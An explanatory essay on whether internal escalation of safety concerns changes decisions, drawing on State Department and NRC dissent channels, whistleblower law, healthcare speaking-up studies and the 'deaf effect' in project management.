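# What makes internal escalation of safety concerns change decisions

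## The steps between raising a concern and changing a decision

Internal escalation means taking a concern past the people who would normally settle it, to someone with more authority or independence. Examples include a nurse who bypasses a junior doctor to call the senior consultant, an engineer who writes to the head of a space agency about a launch, and a researcher at an AI company who takes a worry about a new model to the board. Many organisations that do dangerous work have formal routes for this, such as hotlines, dissent memos and in-house inspectors. A safety concern is a good-faith belief that a product, test, procedure or plan could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

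Many concerns are acknowledged but never change a decision. An acknowledgement confirms only that someone received or read the concern. A changed decision is a stop, a delay, an added safeguard or an altered plan that would not have happened without the concern. The US State Department, for example, has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, through which diplomats can object to foreign policy. Under the rules in the department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), the director of policy planning had to acknowledge a message within two working days and send a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60, but nobody was obliged to change the policy. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent channels at six US agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, found few public cases in which a dissent led to change or even to serious reconsideration.

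### Disagreement, wrongdoing and going outside

Organisations usually have separate channels for disputes about a judgement, such as whether a seal will fail in cold weather, and reports of wrongdoing, such as a colleague forging the seal's test results. People may raise either kind of concern to prevent the same accident. The State Department reserved its channel for disagreements about policy and directed complaints of lawbreaking, fraud or mismanagement to its inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates it and reports to both its head and Congress. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear power, makes a similar distinction. The directive on its dissent programme (NRC, 2023) defines a "differing professional opinion" as a position that departs from an established technical, legal or policy position, and leaves fraud and misconduct to the inspector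 general.

Whistleblower law also treats policy disagreements differently from evidence of serious problems, and a safety concern can be either. The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* excludes disagreement with lawful, discretionary policy decisions from its definition of a protected disclosure, unless employees reasonably believe they have evidence of certain serious problems. These include lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and, in the wording that the Justice Department quotes, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A federal engineer with specific evidence of danger may therefore be protected even if nobody broke a rule, but one who simply judges the safety margin too thin may not be. The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints, told POGO that the statute's protection for people who use a dissent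 channel was "untested".

Concerns differ in where they are reported as well as in what they are about. The European Union's whistleblower directive distinguishes internal reporting within the organisation, external reporting to the competent authorities, and public disclosure. All three concern "breaches", so a pure disagreement over risk fits poorly here too. Whistleblowing can be internal or external. Its most common definition covers disclosure to anyone who "may be able to effect action", which can include a senior manager in the same organisation. *The Sound of Silence*, by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, takes this definition from Near and Miceli's 1985 work.

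An escalation that starts inside a company can also move outside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI developers, proposes that serious findings go first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if they remain unresolved, and in exceptional cases to government. According to the paper, the later steps may be hard to establish while such assessments are voluntary.

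### From noticing to checking

It takes seven steps to get from a hazard to a working fix. Someone notices the hazard, speaks up, and reaches a person with authority. Then someone assesses the concern, someone decides what to do, staff carry out the fix, and someone checks it. A concern can get lost at any step, and the loss looks different at each one.

A failure at the first step leaves no trace, because the person who would have recognised the danger never saw the data. At the second step, somebody knows about the danger and keeps quiet. A review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned in 2009 described bank supervisors who "saw issues but did not respond" before the financial crisis. In a 2013 survey cited by POGO, only a third of Federal Reserve employees thought it safe to speak up and challenge things.

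The concern must then pass up through managers, who may soften it or hold it back. The State Department's dissent channel exists because William Rogers, then Secretary of State, found that accurate information about the Vietnam War was not reaching him. Under the 1998 rules, a dissent message needed no one's clearance, an ambassador who received one had to authorise its prompt transmission even if they disagreed with it, and the policy planning staff had to send copies at once to the Secretary and other senior officials. *Defining Speaking Up in the Healthcare System* (Kane, Munn and colleagues, 2023) includes this step in its definition of speaking up, which requires that the concern go "to someone with the power to address it".

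A concern can be received and still not be assessed properly. The receiver (the person who hears the concern and can act on it, pass it on or dismiss it) may have made the disputed decision, and people are poor judges of complaints about their own work. To assess a concern, the NRC appoints a panel of specialists who are independent of the issue. Concerns can also fail at the decision itself, where the failure is easier to see. The reviewers agree with the objector, but the person in charge goes ahead anyway, or agrees only after the disputed test has taken place.

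The last two steps get too little attention. An agreed fix without an owner or a deadline tends to be delayed by other work. The NRC directive therefore requires the decision-maker to assign follow-up actions, set completion dates, and tell the person who objected about any delay, the reason for it, and the new schedule. A manager may also mark a fix complete because a new procedure exists, without anyone checking whether staff follow it.

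Some workplaces rearrange the sequence. Staff with stop authority can halt the work first, and the assessment comes afterwards.

An example with invented figures shows how the losses combine. Suppose an organisation's staff have 100 safety concerns in a year and voice 60% of them. Half of the voiced concerns reach someone with authority, who upholds 40% of those, and staff fix half of the concerns upheld. The table shows what happens to the 100 concerns, first at these rates and then with one improvement at a time.

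| Invented example | At the starting rates | Staff voice 90% | Every voiced concern reaches authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Voiced | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Reach someone with authority | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| Upheld | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Fixed | 6 | 9 | 12 |

The number of fixes is a product, 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6, so improving one step multiplies the total by the ratio of that step's new rate to its old one. Raising a rate from 60% to 90% multiplies the total by 1.5, and raising one from 50% to 100% doubles it. Even a campaign that got staff to voice every concern would produce only 10 fixes, because nine in ten voiced concerns would still not lead to one. Making both improvements in the table gives 18.

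Real rates would not stay constant like this. The extra 30 concerns that a campaign brings out might be ones their owners had doubts about. If the receiver upheld 20% of those instead of 40%, they would add 1.5 fixes rather than 3. Losses at later steps also reduce how many people speak up in the first place. Many federal employees told POGO or others that dissent channels are a waste of time, and people who believe that will speak less. A refusal is not always final, though. In *The Voice Cultivation Process*, Satterstrom, Kerrissey and DiBenigno followed a healthcare team for 31 months and counted 208 ideas voiced upwards. Most were rejected in the moment, but 49 of the 208 were implemented despite that apparent rejection because colleagues revived them.

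### When a delay is worth its cost

The 40% in the example is not a defect, because people who raise concerns in good faith are often wrong, or right about the hazard and wrong about its size. Raising it to 100% would produce 15 fixes, some of them to things that were never broken. If the people who receive concerns uphold every one, either they have stopped assessing them or staff have learned to raise only those they are sure about. A refusal can also be useful if it comes with reasons. *Voice is not enough* (Satterstrom, Vogus and colleagues, 2024) points out that the person who spoke can then learn from the refusal and decide whether to drop the idea, start again or press on.

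How strong a concern has to be depends on what is at stake. A delay is worthwhile when

p × H × a > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H its size, a the share of that expected harm which the delay would avert, and C the cost of the delay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engineer sees a 5% chance of a failure costing $200 million. A two-week delay for testing would avert 40% of the expected harm. The delay is then worth 0.05 × $200 million × 0.4 = $4 million. If it costs $1.5 million, the organisation should wait; if it costs $6 million, it should not. Turning the inequality round gives the lowest probability that justifies the delay, C ÷ (H × a), which here is $1.5 million ÷ $80 million, or just under 2%. A concern that is about 98% likely to be mistaken can still deserve two weeks.

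People often forget a, the share of the expected harm that the delay would avert. If nobody tests or repairs anything during the delay, it averts nothing, however large the harm, so an objection is much stronger when it names the test or repair that would fill the time. The rule also compares delay only with going ahead as planned, so it can miss a better option. For example, a one-day check that costs $0.1 million and averts 30% of the expected harm would have a net benefit of $2.9 million, which is better than the $2.5 million from the two-week delay.

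Weather forecasters have used a simpler version for decades. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd. Sending six villagers up the hill for an hour, at $10 each, costs the village $60. A wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. If the villagers save the sheep whenever they come, they should come when the chance of a wolf exceeds 60 ÷ 600, or 10%. If the boy always calls at exactly that probability, and judges it well, it is rational for them to come even though nine in ten of his calls will be false alarms.

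People, including executives, lose patience with false alarms. Roulston and Smith model this by letting the response rate fall as false alarms become more common. In their simplest case, where every forecast probability is equally frequent and acting costs very little compared with the possible loss, the best threshold for sounding the alarm rises from near zero to about 58%. At that threshold, many real dangers would go unmentioned. They propose that forecasters instead give probabilities and leave the decision to whoever bears the costs. The same approach suits safety memos, because someone who writes "unsafe" loses some credibility when nothing goes wrong, while someone who writes "a 5% chance of failure" should not.

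Minimizing average losses is also the wrong goal when one accident could be ruinous. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) considers a hazard that strikes one day in 30, where protection costs a tenth of the potential loss. The warning policy with the lowest average loss raised false alarms on 8% of harmless days, while the policy that best limited losses in an unusually bad month raised them on 23%. This supports tolerating more unnecessary halts than the simple rule would, but not an unlimited number. Forecasting skill tends to vanish for extremely rare events, and Stephenson finds that warnings then save more than they cost on average only if forecasters issue them much less often than the events occur.

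The two sides usually disagree about p, and an accident that has never happened has no past frequency from which to estimate it. The rule doesn't settle that disagreement, but using it requires both sides to state which number they disagree about.

### Why effectiveness is hard to measure

Failed warnings are easier to find than successful ones. Investigators publish the memo a manager ignored before people died, but a warning that delays a launch and prevents an accident leaves them nothing to investigate. Secrecy also hides successes. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), recent Dissent Channel messages have led to new policies, but the messages remain classified. POGO's finding of few public success stories is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it first appears, though it is hardly evidence of success.

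Few organisations publish totals for internal dissent, though these would help. Many of the agencies that POGO examined do not release even the number of dissents they receive. For the State Department, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* cites internal sources who put the number at more than 200 messages between 1971 and 1995, roughly eight a year. The NRC is more open and has charted its staff's formal dissents by year, but a count of filings doesn't show how many changed anything.

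Low counts may mean that staff are afraid or, as some former senior officials suggested to POGO, that they are comfortable disagreeing informally. The NRC expects informal discussion to resolve most differences and does not require staff to track it or keep a written record. If a formal dissent leads to a quick agreement at the screening stage, the employee withdraws it and the case closes. The figures are therefore most likely to miss the concerns that people settle fastest.

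*Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 34 studies and found that the vast majority measured perceptions, or behaviour in classrooms and simulations, rather than speaking up in clinical practice.

The hardest problem is that the decision might have changed anyway. In early 2013 the diplomat David Holmes sent a dissent message arguing that overlapping lines of authority for Afghanistan and Pakistan were hampering American diplomacy. The American Foreign Service Association gave Holmes an award and credited the message with prompting the State Department's leaders to reassess their approach. According to a later press report, the Obama administration planned to dismantle the special representative's office that Holmes had criticised. The Trump administration eventually abolished the post, faster than experts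 said the Obama administration had intended. POGO counts this among the dissent channel's successes, and the reassessment probably was one. The closure is harder to credit to Holmes, since a new administration with its own priorities may have needed no persuading. A more convincing case would have a settled plan on record, a dated objection, and a prompt change that the decision-maker attributed to the objection.

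## How the person who hears a concern responds

The person who hears a concern has to judge whether it is relevant to the decision at hand and whether to believe it. Even if they find it relevant and credible, they need the power and the time to act. They also have to reply, often before they have finished thinking, and the person who raised the concern will remember that reply the next time something looks wrong.

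Researchers have rarely observed how people respond to concerns at work. Lemke (2022), in *Associations of form and function of speaking up in anaesthesia*, observed how anaesthesia staff spoke up and how their colleagues reacted. Barlow, Morse and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, summarise the reactions: colleagues gave a short approval, discussed the point further, rejected it, or answered with a gesture such as rolling their eyes. The person who raised the concern can easily mistake a short approval for a promise to act. When Barlow and colleagues searched the healthcare literature, they found only one other study of people who receive concerns, based on interviews and focus groups with operating theatre staff.

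### What the healthcare reviews measured

Far more research covers people who speak up than people who hear them, and much of it comes from hospitals. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2012. Only a few connected speaking up with what happened to patients. Three studies of communication failures found that junior doctors or nurses could contribute to errors by hesitating to tell a senior doctor something. In another study, 74% to 78% of junior and senior doctors recalled an occasion when a junior had spoken up to prevent harm. These memories suggest that speaking up can work, but they don't show how often it fails. Okuyama and colleagues also report that nurses' speaking up predicted a team's technical performance, though the p-value they print, 0.17, would not normally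 count as evidence of a link.

Five of the studies tested training. Junior doctors spoke up more afterwards in two of them, and more participants felt able to speak up in the other three. These results don't show how the senior doctors responded.

*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) covers 14 attempts to make healthcare staff more willing to speak up or feel safer doing so. Eleven were educational, using simulations, videos, case studies or workshops, and three used facilitated meetings or role play. The results were mixed, and few of the studies had objective measures. In one that did, near misses and serious events that needed a formal investigation fell markedly after a video-based course. Counting these events comes much closer to measuring patient harm than a questionnaire does, but a before-and-after comparison can't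 rule out other causes.

The 34 studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed were mostly inconclusive too. One of the few with harder outcomes was a project in ten US hospitals that used workshops and online resources to improve workplace culture. Culture changed substantially in six of the hospitals, and risk-adjusted death rates fell further in those six than in the other four. But speaking up was one part of that change, and a hospital improving for other reasons might do better on both culture and death rates.

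Another study, which came unusually close to counting changed decisions, followed six years of executive walk-rounds, in which senior managers visit wards and ask staff about safety problems. The hospital resolved 96% of the issues that staff raised, and 73% of the issues had not come up through incident reports or other detection methods. The 96% is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since a resolved issue could be a broken lamp or a lethal drug mix-up. At one UK site, however, walk-rounds became a way of checking up on staff, and in several studies executives responded so poorly that staff had less faith in the hospital's commitment to safety afterwards.

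A later review, *Individual Characteristics That Promote or Prevent Psychological Safety and Error Reporting* (2023), found the same shortage of results. Wawersik, Boutin and colleagues graded 28 articles by the kind of outcome they reported, and only two reported results for the organisation. The true share may be higher, because the review excluded articles that focused on patient outcomes.

### Experiments with surgeons, trainees and anaesthetists

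The clearest experiment on people who hear concerns varied what a surgeon said before anything had gone wrong. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up*, taught 55 medical students on a surgical simulator to burn tissue before cutting it. Each student then assisted at a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. The senior surgeon followed an encouraging script with 28 randomly chosen students, using lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard a discouraging script that included "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." Later the surgeon told every student to cut without burning first.

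Of the encouraged students, 23 (82%) questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 8 (30%) of the discouraged students. A few words from the person in charge therefore made a difference of about 52 percentage points, although five encouraged students still made the mistake. The students held the instruments, so they could prevent the error by declining to cut. A nurse who can only ask the surgeon to stop depends on how the surgeon responds, which the experiment could not measure because its surgeon followed a script.

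Ordinary rudeness may matter less than being told not to ask. *Exposure to incivility does not hinder speaking up* (Vauk, Seelandt and colleagues, 2022) reports that finding from a randomised trial in a realistic simulation. The two results would be compatible if people tolerate an unpleasant colleague but take an instruction to save their questions literally. That explanation is a guess, and people in a simulation don't have to keep working with the rude colleague afterwards.

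Training people to speak up has a weaker record than encouraging them, at least with experienced staff. Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, tested a 50-minute workshop on 71 practising anaesthetists from five Boston institutions. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated operation, and 36, the control group, took it afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave the participant a reason to object. The trained group did no better with any of the three. According to O’Donovan and McAuliffe, only 25% of participants spoke up to the fellow anaesthetist.

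When Raemer and colleagues asked participants what had held them back, the most frequent answers included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and expected repercussions. Participants named knowing the other person as both a hurdle and a help. A workshop that teaches people how to word a concern can't make them surer that the drug dose is wrong.

Other trials are less discouraging. In one that Jones and colleagues describe, anaesthesia nurses and junior doctors who had assertiveness training spoke up more than those who had only general team training. *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, a review of infection control in operating theatres, describes a Swiss trial that compared simulation training for 54 staff with video training for 31. Neither made participants feel significantly safer taking risks with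 colleagues. The simulation group said on a questionnaire that they were more willing to speak up, but this does not show that they would interrupt a surgeon.

Most new courses still train the person who raises a concern. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) tested one for newly qualified nurses, and *Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* (2025) tested one for nursing students. A few projects train the person who hears the concern. ANZCA, the professional college for anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand, describes a workshop based on interviews about how operating theatre staff react when someone challenges them. New Zealand's national team-training programme has been adding the workshop to its course for instructors. O'Donovan and McAuliffe mention a hospital case study in which leaders trained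 in encouraging staff to speak and holding difficult conversations, and became more willing to listen. Neither of these projects was a randomised trial, and nobody appears to have run one that trains receivers and then counts the decisions they change.

Jones and colleagues describe an attempt to introduce open staff discussions at 25 medical practices, which failed at seven. At all seven, a leader, usually the doctor or practice manager, either insisted on controlling the agenda or shut down criticism of the practice, and the staff stopped trying.

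### The deaf effect

Managers often keep paying for a failing software project long after someone has told them it is failing. Researchers call this the "deaf effect". They also call the continued spending "escalation", which is confusing here because an employee who escalates a concern is trying to stop the spending.

Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006), in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, asked participants to play a manager who receives bad news about a project. Those who thought the message relevant were willing to pull back. The reporter's credibility and gender were both key factors in whether participants thought it relevant.

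In a later laboratory experiment, *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014) found that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility, and also from someone whose job did not include reporting it. Participants saw such messages as less relevant and the project as less risky, so they continued it. Men saw less risk than women did, were more willing to take risks, and were more likely to ignore the warning. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, reports that people were also more likely to ignore bad news when they had an illusion of control over the outcome or felt that their workplace was highly political.

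These were role-plays with invented projects, so they are better evidence of whether each factor helps or hurts than of how much it would influence a real executive. The finding about roles still complicates the idea that safety is everyone's job, because the programmer who discovers a flaw may get less of a hearing than an auditor would, even if the programmer knows the most about it. An organisation can give somebody the job of passing on concerns, as England's National Health Service does with its speak-up guardians, but the decision-maker then hears the concern second-hand.

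A receiver should give more weight to a warning from someone who is usually right than to one from someone who objects to everything. But treating the second person's warning as worthless is a mistake, as the earlier example of a possible $200 million failure shows. In that example, a two-week delay cost $1.5 million and would avert 40% of the expected harm. If the receiver starts out thinking the failure is only 1% likely, the delay is worth 0.01 × $200 million × 0.4 = $0.8 million. That is less than it costs, so the receiver should go ahead without the delay.

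Then an engineer with a poor record objects. This engineer would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the failure were coming, but also 40% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of failure after the warning is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.4) ≈ 2.0%

The delay is now worth about $1.6 million, slightly more than it costs. If the engineer gave false alarms only 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 7.5% and the delay would be worth about $6 million. These figures are invented, but whenever the harm is large, even an unreliable colleague can change a close decision. A receiver who dismisses the message as irrelevant never does this calculation.

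### Whether better wording is enough

Many speak-up courses teach staff set phrases for raising a concern respectfully. If the people who hear concerns object mainly to the tone, these phrases should make them much more likely to act.

Tone affects how managers respond to a concern. Management research distinguishes supportive suggestions, which build on what the organisation already does, from challenging ones, which tell it to stop or do something else. Satterstrom and colleagues, drawing on Burris's *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012) and later studies, conclude that managers are more likely to accept an idea on the spot if it sounds supportive and engages with them instead of confronting them. Barlow and colleagues cite an experiment in which business students thought better of messages that offered a solution along with the problem. McClean, Martin and colleagues, in *The social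 consequences of voice*, found that people who proposed improvements, especially men, gained status among their peers and so became more likely to emerge as leaders, while pointing out problems did not raise people's status.

A safety concern nearly always challenges someone, since it asks them to stop or change what they planned to do. Sometimes the speaker can turn it into a proposal, for example by asking for a one-day check of a part instead of saying that the part will fail. But an employee may see a danger long before anyone knows how to fix it, and a manager who welcomes only solutions will hear about the danger late.

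Barlow, Watson and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wording in *The influence of professional identity on how the receiver receives and responds*. They asked 208 clinicians at an Australian health service to imagine that a colleague had caught them either entering an infectious patient's room without protective clothing or not washing their hands between patients. Each participant read one considerate message and one abrupt, patronising one, then rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable the colleague's behaviour was.

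| Receivers | Number | Considerate message | Abrupt message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses and midwives | 142 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Allied health staff, such as physiotherapists | 44 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Doctors | 22 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

Considerate wording made a large difference to nurses and allied health staff. The difference among doctors was smaller and not statistically significant. Barlow and colleagues suggest that doctors found both versions reasonably acceptable, but the study may equally have included too few doctors, since it needed about 50 in each group to detect a medium-sized effect. The evidence is therefore weakest for the people who usually have the most authority on a ward. Finding a message acceptable also doesn't mean acting on it, and washing one's hands is a much smaller concession than postponing an operation.

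The same research group then ran a more realistic study, using 22 simulated ward rounds. A member of the group played a junior nurse who was worried that an elderly patient who had already fallen at home was about to go back there without support. Across the simulations, 138 clinicians acted as the discharge team. The nurse was polite and wordy in half the simulations and curt in the other half. In both, she hinted at the problem and hoped the team would take it up, as junior staff often do. She said plainly that she was concerned only if someone asked for more detail.

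Afterwards the clinicians discussed what had helped or hindered them as receivers, and the researchers counted the points they made. The clinicians mentioned obstacles 155 times after the curt version and 106 times after the polite one. They cited the content of the message as helpful 57 times after the polite version and only 6 times after the curt one. Yet across both versions, the largest group of obstacles, 100 out of 261, concerned the receivers themselves. Some had started looking for a fix before they understood the problem, and some did not know how to manage their own reaction or phrase a reply. Better wording from the nurse would not have solved these problems. The counts cover only what the clinicians discussed in the debriefing, and don't measure whether the patient went home.

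Evidence from outside hospitals suggests that a colleague's support may help a concern in ways that rewording it can't. In experiments by Bain and colleagues, summarised by Satterstrom and colleagues, people rated an idea more highly when a co-worker publicly endorsed it and credited the person who had proposed it. This was true regardless of how the proposer had framed the idea and whether the proposer was a man or a woman. The co-worker gained status too. A worried employee may therefore do better to look for a colleague who agrees than to spend the same time rewording the memo.

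Considerate wording takes little effort and is probably worth teaching, but these studies show that it is not enough. It does not help when the receiver thinks the speaker has no right to raise the matter, or controls the agenda and refuses to include it. Softening a message can also hide its content, as a hint does. An engineer's manner does not affect the chance that a seal will fail, so an organisation that listens only to tactful people will miss some of the dangers that others have noticed.

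### How rejected suggestions survive

The person who hears a concern often says no at first. The healthcare team that Satterstrom and colleagues followed put 49 apparently rejected suggestions into practice 41 to 74 weeks after they were first proposed.

In their later paper, Satterstrom and colleagues describe several common reasons why receivers turned ideas down. Some receivers thought an idea was unimportant or unworkable, sometimes because they did not know what staff in other roles could do. Some did not understand the problem because they had never done the job that produced it. People in powerful roles were sometimes unwilling to hand over work they regarded as theirs, or to take on work they did not want. Only some of these reasons concern the merits of the idea, and a speaker who misreads the reason will make the wrong case, such as by offering more data about a problem to a doctor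 whose real objection is to giving up a task.

Colleagues kept ideas under consideration in five ways. Sometimes they vouched for an idea repeatedly in the months after it was raised. Sometimes the original speaker persisted and others helped to develop the idea. When an idea would shift work from one role to another, people in both roles planned the change together. Sometimes someone named a specific weakness in the proposal, which gave the rest of the team a problem to solve. Colleagues also returned to some stalled ideas after an unexpected event made them urgent.

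Harvard Business Review's *How the Best Teams Keep Good Ideas Alive* (2022), by the same researchers, gives examples. A nurse overwhelmed by phone calls suggested other ways of handling them. The doctor thanked her but said the problem was too big to fix. Her teammates kept raising the idea, even while she was on maternity leave, and by the time she returned they were trying new ways of routing calls. A receptionist asked for staff to have a seat at leadership meetings and was refused several times. She then volunteered to liaise between the team and its leaders, and became so useful to both that she got the seat.

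According to the same article, the surest way to kill an idea was to say nothing about what was wrong with it. When colleagues get only polite thanks, they have no specific objection to answer, such as one about cost or staffing.

The 49 successes came from one team and were mostly improvements to the way it worked, which could wait a year. An objection to an operation or a launch has a deadline. A colleague who revives a concern about an operation 41 weeks later can help only future patients, which is one argument for letting staff halt the work before anyone has ruled on their concern. Persistence is better suited to recurring dangers, such as an understaffed night shift or a test that engineers skip before every release.

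A warm reception does little to ensure that a concern is acted on. In *Overcoming Walls and Voids*, Kerrissey, Satterstrom and colleagues (2024) interviewed nurses at four hospitals about what happened to their ideas. Some nurses met what the researchers call walls, where managers dismissed them in advance or asked for suggestions they had no intention of using. Others met voids, where managers welcomed ideas that then got lost in the bureaucracy or drifted because nobody was responsible for them. A nurse whose idea has fallen into a void may wait months before realising that no one is working on it, and so take longer to try someone else than a nurse who hit a wall.

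## Dissent channels that promise a reply and those that require a ruling

Some government agencies try to prevent this kind of drift through a dissent channel, a formal route for employees to disagree with a policy or a technical judgement. The agency names an official who has to answer. The State Department promises employees who use its Dissent Channel a letter explaining the existing policy, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a programme for differing professional opinions in which an official must decide whether the employee is right.

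POGO drew this distinction in its 2020 study, which covered those two agencies, NASA, the Energy Department, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and the drug evaluation centre of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In POGO's terms, a reporting mechanism makes sure leaders know about a dissent, while a resolution mechanism investigates the dispute and settles the agency's position. POGO judged that resolution mechanisms take longer and demand more of leaders' time, but are much more likely to produce identifiable changes.

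The type of dispute may explain part of that difference. Resolution mechanisms exist mostly in agencies where dissent is technical, and specialists can test a claim about a pipe's strength more easily than a claim about how to end a war. A written ruling also makes a change easier to identify. An earlier study for the NRC concluded that leaders' commitment was probably the most important condition for a good dissent process, but POGO did not have enough information to judge how well the agencies met that condition.

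### How a diplomat gets a reply

Under the State Department's 1998 rules, diplomats should try to settle a disagreement through ordinary channels before using the Dissent Channel. The policy planning staff, which advises the Secretary of State, can reject a message that does not qualify, such as a complaint about a personnel matter. If the staff accept a message, they acknowledge it, circulate copies and draft the reply. The chair of the Secretary's Open Forum, an association of younger officers set up in 1967 to bring new ideas to the Secretary, monitors the channel and must clear each reply. The diplomat has no right of appeal.

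The Dissent Channel's main advantage is that it skips the layers of approval that slow an ordinary cable. POGO describes how one diplomat, Amelia Shaw, tried the ordinary route to get the department to ask Congress to change the citizenship rules for children born abroad to unmarried American mothers. Getting one cable approved took six months, which Shaw called "excruciating", and the department kept its position. Shaw still regarded the Dissent Channel as a last resort.

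No one in this process is independent of the policy. The people who draft the reply work for the Secretary, and the Open Forum's chair checks that they followed the rules but does not rule on who is right. Several former employees told POGO that recent replies might just restate the administration's position. A dissenter in 1975 called the reply "mealy-mouthed".

Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat with 20 years' experience, used the channel about five years after the invasion of Iraq to challenge the US embassy's political strategy there. He remembers hearing that someone had raised his memo at a National Security Council meeting, but does not recall a formal reply, and the policy stayed the same. Long afterwards, policy planning staff said informally that the memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

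### How a nuclear engineer gets a ruling

The NRC has one formal process for objecting before a decision and another for objecting afterwards. The first, called non-concurrence, lets an employee who helped write or review a draft document formally refuse to agree with it. According to the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, the main purpose is to make sure that managers hear, understand and consider the objection. The manager responsible for the document can still approve it.

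Once the agency has an official position in a signed and dated document, an employee who disagrees can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC's 2023 directive describes the process as it stood before the latest changes. The employee filled in a form that identified the existing position, the document that established it, the opposing view and its significance for safety. The programme's manager screened the form and could arrange a meeting to settle the matter quickly. If that failed, the case went to an independent panel, which the employee had a say in setting up.

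The panel wrote a report with conclusions and recommendations. An office director, a regional administrator or one of their deputies then issued a decision with reasons. This official could disagree with the panel's advice. An employee who lost could appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reported directly to them. Contractors could file an opinion but could not appeal.

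| | State Department Dissent Channel | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion (2023 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Foreign policy | A draft document | An established position |
| Who examines the objection | Policy planning staff | Managers handling the document | An independent panel |
| What the employee receives | A substantive reply | A response before the document is final | A decision with reasons |
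| Time | Normally 30–60 working days | 59 business days on average | Goal of 135 business days |
| Next step for the employee | None | A differing professional opinion | An appeal, with a goal of 77 business days |

The form probably does as much as the panel to make a ruling possible, because an engineer who has to name the document and the sentence they think is wrong gives the panel a question it can answer. Cassidy's criticism of a whole political strategy would have been much harder to put on such a form. The two NRC processes also apply at different times. A manager can change a draft by rewriting it, but changing an established position may mean telling a power station's owner that something the NRC approved last year is no longer acceptable.

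### What the Dhaka and Kabul messages changed

The best-known dissent in the State Department's history was sent before the channel had any procedures. In April 1971 the Pakistani army was killing civilians in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, authorised a telegram that described a "selective genocide", urged the Nixon administration to intervene and predicted that a new nation would emerge. The Foreign Service Journal (2023) attributes the telegram to seven members of the consulate's staff, while the Congressional Research Service counts Blood and 20 others.

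Bangladesh became independent that December, so the prediction was right. But the administration continued to favor Pakistan, because Nixon was friendly with its president and wanted to use the country as a counterweight to the Soviet Union in the region. The administration also pressed the Secretary of State to reassign Blood to Washington.

The telegram won support inside the State Department for its authors' view of the killings. According to The Foreign Service Journal, it also helped to create the Dissent Channel, though that change was already under way. A reform task force had recommended in November 1970 that officers should be free to submit dissenting statements. The department adopted the principle in February 1971 but did not say who should receive the statements or what should happen to them. The first instructions for submitting them came in November 1971, seven months after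 Blood's telegram. A duty to reply would probably have made little difference in Blood's case, because the president had read the situation differently and had other aims.

The Afghanistan message of July 2021 is harder to judge. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul had sent it through the Dissent Channel on 13 July. They warned that the city could fall soon after American troops left, and urged the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had helped the United States. The next day the White House announced an operation to fly some of those Afghans out.

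The message can hardly have caused that announcement, since President Biden had promised in June to relocate Afghans who had worked with American forces, and officials had been planning the flights for weeks. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later told Congress that some of the message's proposals were already in motion when it arrived. If the message changed anything, it was how quickly officials prepared in the month between its arrival and the fall of Kabul on 15 August, and by then they could see the same danger every day in the Taliban's advance.

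The Congressional Research Service names one dissent message that appears to have affected policy. The message, sent in 1992 about Bosnia, has been credited with helping to bring about the Dayton Accords, which ended the war there in 1995. It leaked, so press coverage may have mattered more than the channel. The accords also followed three more years of war, the massacre at Srebrenica and a NATO bombing campaign.

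### Whether the State Department's channel contains dissent

The historian Hannah Gurman argues in *The Dissent Papers* (2012) that the Dissent Channel serves largely to contain dissent. On this view, it gives unhappy diplomats a confidential place to object, which keeps their objections out of the newspapers without obliging anyone to act on them.

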